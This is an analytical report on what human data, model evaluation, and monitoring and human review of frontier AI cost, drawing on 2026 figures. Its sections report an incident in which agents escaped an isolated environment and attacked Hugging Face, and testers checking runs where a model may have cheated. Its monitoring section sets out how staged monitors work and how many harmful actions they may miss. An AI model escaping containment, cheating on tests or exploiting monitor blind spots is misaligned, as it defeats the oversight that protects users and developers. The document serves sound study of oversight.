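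Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices for individual records in China, citing unnamed people in the industry. Suppliers ask model developers for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a recording of a complete piece of work. These prices are for sought-after material, and buyers have become more careful. Some now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is disorganised.

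Advertised pay varies just as widely. The ifeng feature describes a writer who answered an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour, but that is an offer for one role and doesn't indicate average pay. Kandpal and Raffel cite a range of $1 to $50 an hour for annotation, from a 2023 source.

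### The cost of a preference-labelling campaign

A preference-labelling campaign pays people to compare pairs of answers. The following example uses the $45 wage from the ifeng feature and the two-thirds of revenue that Mercor pays contractors. The other inputs are assumptions: 100,000 comparisons, six minutes for each, a second person repeating 20 percent of them as a check, and 10 percent discarded as unreliable.

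- First judgements: 100,000 × 6 ÷ 60 = 10,000 hours
- Quality checks: 20 percent of 10,000 = 2,000 hours
- Pay: 12,000 hours × $45 = $540,000
- Price to the developer: $540,000 ÷ ⅔ = $810,000
- Price per usable comparison: $810,000 ÷ 90,000 = $9

Workers receive $4.50 of the $9 paid for each comparison, for six minutes at $45 an hour. Checking, discarded work and the supplier's share make up the other $4.50, so an estimate that multiplies the number of comparisons by the wage alone would miss half the cost.

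The table repeats the calculation for other raters, with the same rates of checking and discarding.

| Raters | Hourly pay | Minutes per comparison | Price to the developer | Price per usable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid annotators | $1 | 6 | $18,000 | $0.20 |
| Writers | $45 | 6 | $810,000 | $9 |
| Experts at $100 an hour | $100 | 6 | $1.8 million | $20 |
| Attorneys comparing long legal answers | $400 | 30 | $36 million | $400 |

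The price of a comparison thus varies by a factor of 2,000, so it is hard to estimate a dataset's cost from the number of comparisons alone. A developer would presumably ask attorneys for far fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

Paid minutes can also understate the work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task, while workers received no pay for assignments that ran over. If raters in the example needed eight minutes but were paid for six, the developer's cost would stay the same and their effective wage would fall from $45 to about $34 an hour. A study that counted hours worked would then find a third more human effort than one that relied on invoices.

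In preference optimisation, human comparisons can easily cost more than compute, whether the developer wants them for safety, capability or both. Olmo 3's preference-optimisation stage used about 67,000 chip-hours, including experiments, which would cost about $135,000 at $2 an hour. The $810,000 for the writers' comparisons is six times as much.

### Whether data costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data costs more than training compute for leading models as a whole. They estimated that the combined 2024 revenue of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training six leading models of that year.

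They acknowledge that their comparison includes only the final training runs. If those runs took 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for three companies, labelling would come to only 30 to 70 percent of research compute. Labelling companies also have customers other than the developers of those six models, which makes the ratio of labelling to compute costs too high. Some developers employ their own labellers, which makes it too low.

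Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of the growth to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. The 88 looks like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a tiny company counts as much as a large one. It can't be the growth of the whole market, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and Mercor's gain of $99 million could not have multiplied the total many times over.

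Zhu and Kang compared data and compute costs directly for two smaller models, assuming a price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning, which would cost $14 million, 28 times the $500,000 spent on compute. The 600 examples used for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would cost $60,000, against $360 for compute. The $100 price is plausible for expert work. A task that took a $45-an-hour writer four hours would cost the developer $270 before any checks, and a quick comparison would cost far less. But Zhu and Kang say the price applies if people, rather than another model, produced the labels, and MiniMax did not disclose its labelling costs. The $14 million is therefore a replacement cost, like Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, not evidence of what MiniMax paid.

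Figures for 2026 suggest that the largest developers spend far more on compute than on human labelling. In the first half of the year, model developers paid the labelling company Mercor a total of $559 million, while Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for purposes other than serving users. Mercor has several competitors, and nobody has published an industry total that includes in-house experts. Even so, to match that compute spending, Anthropic would have had to pay labelling companies more than ten times what Mercor received from all developers combined.

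The balance could still shift as free text runs out. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue predicts that by 2030 developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data, by licensing private collections, scanning books and hiring experts to create tasks. This is one writer's forecast, and $100 billion is 50 times Mercor's annualised revenue in June 2026. willdepue also expects a significant fraction of compute budgets to go to data, which would make the spending harder to find in company accounts.

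## Studies of what evaluation costs

Developers don't publish a separate figure for evaluation, but several outside testers have published what their evaluations cost. The amounts range from under $2 for one attempt at one task to $1.9 million for a laboratory trial. Human work often costs more than running the model.

### The parts of an evaluation

| Part | What the tester pays for | How often the cost recurs |
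|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Specialists who devise problems and check that the scoring works | Once per benchmark, plus repairs |
| Human baselines | People who attempt the same tasks, for comparison | Once per task |
| Model runs | Chip time or access fees | For every model |
| Repeated runs | More of the same, to reduce the effect of chance | For every model |
| Grading | Software or people who mark the results | For every model |
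| Secure facilities | Isolated computers, access controls, sometimes a laboratory | Mostly fixed |
| Expert interpretation | Specialists who read records of the runs and judge what a score means | For every model |

METR, a US non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff connect a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act step by step, and adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks. They then launch six attempts at each task in the main set, about 1,000 in all. The process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people check the attempts in which the model may have cheated. The attempts alone would in theory take a day.

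Security adds to the cost of evaluation. In an August security update, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit for running public models. Others probed its systems in May, and METR increased its spending on security. Testers also have to contain the models they test. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

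The one-off cost of creating a benchmark matters less when it is spread over many models. METR (2026), in a post on lessons from a biology trial, estimates that VCT, a virology benchmark, cost $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. If testers use a $0.4 million benchmark on 40 models, it costs $10,000 per model. But METR adds that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. If the benchmark is useful for only ten models, the cost rises to $40,000 per model.

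### Runs, repetitions and the margin of error

The recurring cost of testing one model is roughly:

run cost = tasks × repetitions × cost per attempt + grading

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the tester runs each five times, and each attempt costs $2. The runs cost $1,000. Software marks the answers, but a specialist paid $100 an hour also checks one attempt in ten, at 15 minutes each. Those 50 checks add $1,250, for a total of $2,250. If each attempt costs $50 instead, the runs cost $25,000 and the same checking is a small part of the total.

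Testers repeat runs because a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move a score from its true value:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At a success rate of 50 percent, 100 independent attempts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 400 give 2.5. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many.

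Repeating a task is less informative than adding a new one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task gives new information only if it is in the mixed third. The table assumes that the model passes those tasks half the time and that an attempt costs $2.

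| Design | Attempts | Cost of runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | $200 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, four times each | 400 | $800 | 4.3 points |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | $800 | 2.5 points |

These errors apply when the tester wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. For that purpose, the last design is clearly better, but it requires writing 300 more tasks. A tester who cares only about the original 100 tasks can halve the error, from 2.9 points to 1.4, by running each task four times.

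### Agent benchmarks and the rising cost of the best models

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Token prices varied widely between models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 costing 150 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash per input token and nearly 190 times as much per output token.

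The $40,000 paid for computing, not staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an engineer at a leading laboratory costs $330,000 a year, so the same sum would pay for about six weeks of one engineer's time. The team wrote its own software to run tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Before that, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Staff time therefore probably cost more than the runs, even at university salaries.

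Mistakes also add to the cost of evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for a significant number of runs when they learned from an automated reading of the logs that data leakage had invalidated one agent's results, and they had to exclude that agent.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses later data from the same leaderboard and puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. All 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark, cost about $46,000, or $190 on average. Eight runs at that average would cost $1,520, nearly twice the median, so a few expensive agents probably account for much of the total.

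Such figures go out of date quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, but the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year, because the best models were larger and wrote out more reasoning.

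For example, suppose testing today's best model costs $1,000. If these trends continue, a year later testing a model that gets the same score would cost $100 to $200, but testing the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. A tester with a constant budget could therefore afford fewer tests of the newest models each year.

The evidence for the rise is thin because it comes from only seven record-setting models for the science benchmark and five each for mathematics and coding. The coding data are also too sparse to establish that the price of a fixed score fell. When Gundlach and colleagues looked at all models, not only the best, the average cost of running the coding benchmark stayed roughly constant, though a few models cost thousands of dollars to test.

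These figures are for one run of each benchmark. Epoch AI, which supplied the token counts, often runs a benchmark 8 to 16 times, so its bill would be that many times higher.

### A fixed budget and an open one

A tester can control these costs by setting a limit for each attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 or 72 hours. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Of the five models Epoch AI tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved 2.

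Epoch AI gives the cost of Astra's run as roughly $20,000, close to the maximum of 68 × $300 = $20,400. The $20,000 figure is what the run would have cost if the $300 limit had held, but at OpenAI's prices it came to about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracking the spending used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom also struck out a third solution because it had cost $405, which was over the limit.

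The other four models used their full budgets on every problem, about $82,000 in total, and solved none. The spending was still useful because it showed that only the newest model had the ability.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Astra's total rose to five problems, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| | Benchmark run, at the $300 limit | All attempts |
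|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2 | 5 |
| Compute cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per problem solved | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

The successful attempts, including repeat solutions of the same problem, cost about $4,600 together, or 2 percent of the total. If a company reported only the cost of its successful attempts, the work would look almost 50 times cheaper than it was. The $44,000 isn't a forecast of the next solution's cost, because Epoch AI chose the extra attempts unsystematically and spent some of the money on problems that Astra had already solved.

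Checking the proofs by computer saved a great deal of human work. In First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that First Proof must repeat this effort for every new system. But Lean shifts part of the work to the model, which has to translate its argument into code. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Lean can only confirm that a proof is correct, so mathematicians still have to work out whether it contains important new ideas. The $220,000 doesn't include their time.

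The benchmark may also not stay useful for long. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may learn those solutions in training, which would leave fewer problems for a fair test.

### Human baselines and a laboratory trial

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. To estimate how long each task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it, and averages the times of those who succeed.

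For long tasks, most of these times are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a comment on the original study, gives one reason: METR mostly cut off human attempts at eight hours and let people drop tasks on which they were making no progress.

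Filling the gap would not be very expensive. If each of the 26 remaining tasks takes 16 hours, and METR pays three people $100 an hour to try each one, the total is about $125,000. Some attempts would fail, so METR might need to pay for two or three times as many. The harder part may be finding enough skilled people willing to spend two days on an artificial task.

Model runs cost far less than human attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current leading models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost. If a human attempt costs $1,600, a model's attempt would cost about $48 and six attempts about $288. However, METR pays to measure how long people take only once and can use those times for every later model.

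Adding long tasks also makes the results more precise. METR increased the number from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central value to 2.3 times. METR still calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. More runs of the strongest models would do little to fix this, because METR has too few long tasks and too few measurements of how long people take to complete them.

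Some human baselines cost less. In its *FrontierMath competition*, which measured how people do on its mathematics problems, Epoch AI offered each participant $150 for 4.5 hours, or about $33 an hour, and the top performers a share of a $10,000 prize pool.

Trials that measure whether AI helps people do something dangerous cost much more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory skills for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people to use the internet alone or with leading AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory with the equipment and safety rules for moderately hazardous organisms. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

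According to METR's post on the trial, it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. The cost comes to about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each of the roughly 22,600 hours participants attended.

Even at this price, the main result was imprecise. In the main test, 5.2 percent of participants with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The results gave some evidence against a very large effect, and some signs that AI helped people get further through the individual steps.

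Halving the standard error would take about 612 participants and, at the same cost per person, $7.6 million. The true figure might be lower because, according to METR's post, most of the costs were fixed.

The trial was also slow. Four leading models came out while it was running, and developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post therefore proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can run for every model. It says a shortage of capable staff, especially people who can manage operations, is a bigger obstacle than money.

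### Who pays outside evaluators

METR's budget was around $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's summary of charity data, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can't turn this funding into evaluations immediately because, as Business Standard reports, it has struggled to hire enough researchers.

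Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. These grants also pay for research on other subjects, so they overstate what Epoch AI has for evaluation. A separate grant of $600,000 in July 2026 was for compute. At list prices, the Erdős attempts with Astra alone would cost more than a third of that grant.

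Governments bear some of the costs of evaluation. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute developed Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which METR and Epoch AI both use. Inspect saves other evaluators money, but the institute's spending on it doesn't appear in their budgets.

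AI companies contribute mainly by giving free access to their models. METR says it has not accepted funding from them but uses "significant free tokens". Its founder, posting as ElizabethBarnes, writes that several companies also give it free access for research that isn't part of a specific evaluation.

When a developer gives an evaluator free access, the developer pays for the chips and the evaluator's donors pay for the staff. As with Anthropic's internal usage, the list price overstates what the chips cost. At Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026, access listed at $40,000 would cost the developer no more than about $6,000. The evaluator may record no spending, or may record the access as a donation. *Financial Transparency*, by MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, lists access to OpenAI's products as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000.

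An evaluator that relies on free access is in a weaker position than one that pays, because the developer can withdraw that access. Industry funding can come with safeguards. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers' summary of the laboratory trial, lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as one of three funders. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

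The question of who pays outside evaluators has become more urgent since Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let them work inside the companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the source of funding is still unclear.

### Telling efficiency from neglect

The share of research compute that a developer spends on evaluation is a poor guide to the quality of its tests. One developer could spend 1 percent because it has dropped uninformative tasks, automated its grading and reused good human baselines, while another could spend the same share running a few old tests once. The same is true of the 2 to 22 percent recorded by small open projects. High spending isn't proof of quality either. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason for longer, which usually costs more, lowered their accuracy in most of the comparisons they ran.

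To tell the two developers apart, an outsider would need to know what their tests could have detected. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. A developer that makes 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the developer needs about 3,000 runs, which would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. A report that the model "showed no dangerous behaviour" is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

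The budget for each attempt matters for the same reason. Three of the five Erdős problems that Astra solved cost more than $300 each time, and it solved two of those in only one of three attempts. If these had been tests of a dangerous ability, a tester who made one attempt at each problem with a $300 limit would probably have missed all three. With a one-in-three chance of success, a tester needs eight attempts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the ability at least once. A developer should publish its spending limit, the number of attempts, and how the results change when it raises the limit. Gundlach and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish the price and resources behind their scores.

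A developer that claims to have saved money by using fewer tasks can show that the smaller set ranks earlier models in the same order as the full set. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cautions, however, that seven of its eight benchmarks had results for only 13 to 38 agents, too few to select tasks from the data with confidence. A small set that worked for past models may also miss a new kind of failure.

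It is also useful to know which risks the developer did not test, how long testers had before release, whether anyone read the logs, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. Spending figures include none of this. The largest companies can rarely justify leaving tests out because of their price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on compute every 25 minutes as the whole laboratory trial cost. A shortage of qualified staff, or of time before a release, more plausibly explains why tests are left out.

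## Measurements of what monitoring and human review cost

Oversight of a running system typically starts with an automated monitor, which reads some of the system's activity and flags anything suspicious. People then review some of the flags, so the cost is compute for the monitor and wages for the reviewers.

### Formulas for compute and staff time

monitoring overhead = share of activity monitored × (monitor's compute ÷ system's compute on the same activity)

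staff hours = flags that people review × minutes per flag ÷ 60

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week and use 500,000 chip-hours. A monitor reads 80 percent of the actions, and reading an action takes 10 percent of the compute the agent used to produce it. The monitoring overhead is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent, or 40,000 chip-hours, which cost $80,000 at $2 an hour. If the monitor flags one in 1,000 of the actions it reads, people have 800 flags to review. At 15 minutes each, the review takes 200 hours, or five people working full time for the week, and costs $33,000 at $165 an hour.

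If the company makes the monitor more sensitive and it flags twice as many actions, the staff cost doubles and the compute cost stays the same. The company could have a second, more careful monitor check the flags before people do. Even if this monitor used as much compute on each flagged action as the agent had, it would need only 400 chip-hours, or $800. If it dismissed 90 percent of the flags, it would save 180 hours of review, worth $29,700. Companies therefore have a strong reason to put several automated stages before human review, though reviewers would not see any real problems that those stages dismissed.

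### What OpenAI's 20 percent is a percentage of

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reported how much compute its new monitoring uses. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the figure at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to updating the model, so the 20 percent is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, or even of its research compute.

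OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an existing OpenAI model. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The requirement does not cover pre-training or work without tools. OpenAI had previously monitored some internal work, mainly its staff's use of frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs.

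Monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the compute of a whole reinforcement learning run because only part of the run is inference. In Olmo 3's final run for the larger Think model, the chips that generated answers accounted for 71 percent of the chip-hours. In a run divided the same way, monitoring at 20 percent of inference would add about 14 percent to the run's compute. If monitored inference made up a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would add 2 percent to that total. OpenAI cautions that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so 20 percent may be a poor estimate for any particular one.

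In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the model's tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

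A response time like this costs money even in a week without alerts. To keep one person on duty at all hours, a company needs about 4.4 employees working 2,000 hours a year, so three teams would need 13. At $330,000 per employee, the total would be $4.3 million a year. This is probably an upper limit, because staff on call can do other work between alerts. The formula based on minutes per flag would leave this cost out entirely.

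*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring. Astra was unreleased at the time and the other work the monitoring covered was training and evaluation, so there were few customers to bill.

The 20 percent figure also leaves out one-off costs. OpenAI writes that isolating its research systems more strictly took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the company spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. At 20 percent overhead, that money would pay to monitor $20 million to $75 million of inference.

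### Anthropic's classifiers, from 24 percent to about 1 percent

Since 2025, Anthropic has published overheads for a narrower kind of monitor, classifier models that read conversations with Claude and stop those that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read Claude's output. Together they added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model.

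*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three later designs. The first replaces the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the input and uses about 50 percent more compute than the earlier system. The second puts a classifier that uses less compute in front of the exchange classifier, which then reads only what the first one flags. The third adds linear probes, which are simple calculations on the internal activity that Claude already produces when writing an answer.

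Cunningham and colleagues give the savings as ratios, which the table converts into overheads. The exchange classifier's overhead is the 23.7 percent multiplied by 1.5. Dividing that overhead by 5.4 gives the figure for the two-stage version, and dividing it by 40 gives the figure for the final one.

| Design | Overhead | Refusals or flags |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% more refusals, Claude.ai conversations |
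| Exchange classifier | about 36% | Set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats |
| Two stages | about 6.6% | Second stage set to flag 0.1% of the same chats |
| Two stages with probes, 2026 | about 0.9% or less | 0.05% flagged, production traffic |

The last three overheads are approximate because the classifiers did not all guard the same model. The earlier system in the 2026 comparison guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. A classifier's percentage overhead is lower when the model it guards takes more compute to run, even if the classifier uses the same amount of compute.

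The two-stage design is a good test of the overhead formula. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and processes all traffic, while the second processes about 10 percent. If the second classifier's compute is set to 1, the total is 1 × ⅓ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Staging accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving, because an updated second classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from the first stage and any other changes.

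Refusals are another drawback of monitoring, since a customer whose harmless request the system blocks gets no answer. The 0.38 percent figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and given sampling error the true increase could be anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 percent. The 0.05 percent figure comes from a trial in which the new system ran on live traffic in the background. The two rates correspond to 3,800 and 500 interruptions per million conversations, assuming that both studies counted the same unit. Some of those interruptions were presumably justified. The 0.1 percent values in the table are targets that the researchers set in advance, so they aren't evidence of improvement.

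The 20-fold difference in overhead between OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's classifiers doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because the two systems do different tasks. The classifiers look for a few subjects in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators must determine whether a long series of actions by an agent amounts to unauthorised access or data theft. Both systems start with detectors that read the model's internal activity and use little compute, so most of OpenAI's overhead probably comes from the later stages. If so, it could fall considerably as the detectors get better at selecting what to pass on.

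### How much of its agents' activity Anthropic checks

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three groups of measurements that AI companies could publish about themselves, covering the share of research done by AI, the oversight of agents, and the division of compute. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the oversight measurements are how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes, and how often the agents' behaviour is flagged.

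*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screened every action before the agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, gives the results as 100 percent coverage, 0.002 percent blocked and about 50 human reviews a week. Neither its table nor the reports by Soni and Engadget give the time until review.

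People could not have done this screening. At 10 seconds per decision, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly 17,000 people, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees. About 21,000 actions were blocked in the month (one in 47,000), and reviewing them all at 10 minutes each would have taken 21 people working full time. Fifty reviews a week come to about 220 in August. If all of them concerned blocked actions, people reviewed about 1 percent of the blocks, and one or two employees could have done the work even at an hour per review.

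The low blocking rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the monitor missed. If all 21,000 blocks were justified, the monitor missed about 2,300 harmful actions that month if it catches 90 percent of them, and 21,000 if it catches half. The blocking rate would be 0.002 percent in both cases. 박정환 writes that to verify the oversight figures, outsiders would need the monitor's detection rate on known misbehaviour and tests by an independent team that tries to make the monitor fail.

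Anthropic wants its promised outside evaluators to monitor these measures. It also expects the numbers to change if AI companies coordinate to slow development. None of the three oversight results includes the compute used for screening, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent.

### What people catch when they approve each action

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Data from Anthropic suggest that this takes a lot of human effort and catches very little. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of the requests, according to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless that relays figures from an Anthropic announcement. In an accompanying trial with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89 percent.

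Human review can cost thousands of dollars per dangerous command caught. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person takes 10 seconds to answer each request, reviewing 1,000 requests takes 2.8 hours and costs about $460 at $165 an hour. At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, the company pays about $3,400 in staff time for each dangerous command stopped.

Anthropic published the figures when it made the automatic mode the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison, although *Unless* argues that it had no commercial reason to make human approval look bad. Paid testers may also be less careful than people working on their own files. Both are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to account for a 75-point gap on their own.

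Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 percent to about 9 percent. A count of approvals would therefore show less oversight by experienced users, even though they interrupt more often.

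### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on human review comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague usually checks before the company adopts it. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

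Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's review rates to these volumes, on the assumption that the rates refer to the same two periods.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
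|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People did more reviews in total, but most of the additional ones were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

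The number of pull requests that people reviewed rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.6-fold per reviewer. He and colleagues say that the load per reviewer doubled, but they divided the growth in all pull requests, including those that no person reviewed, by the growth in reviewers.

The average review time of a developer's pull requests also rose by about 12 percent after the developer started using AI. AI-written changes had longer delays in review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. These times are intervals between timestamps in the company's records, and a change can spend days in review while somebody works on it for only ten minutes. The study therefore doesn't measure the minutes of work per item used in the staff-time formula.

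If a review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, reviewing all 44.3 pull requests that a developer submits in a month once would take 11 hours and cost about $1,100. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July, so thorough human review could cost more than the tool that wrote the code.

The company did not assign AI tools at random, and developers who adopted them early were already much more productive than the rest. To account for this, He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate of AI's effect on output is 1.46-fold, well below the raw 2.09-fold. The review figures only describe a trend at one company, so they can't establish how much of the change AI caused. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools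 and encouraged developers to use them, so the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The effect on quality is also uncertain. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures would detect a sudden collapse in quality, but they miss many defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code.

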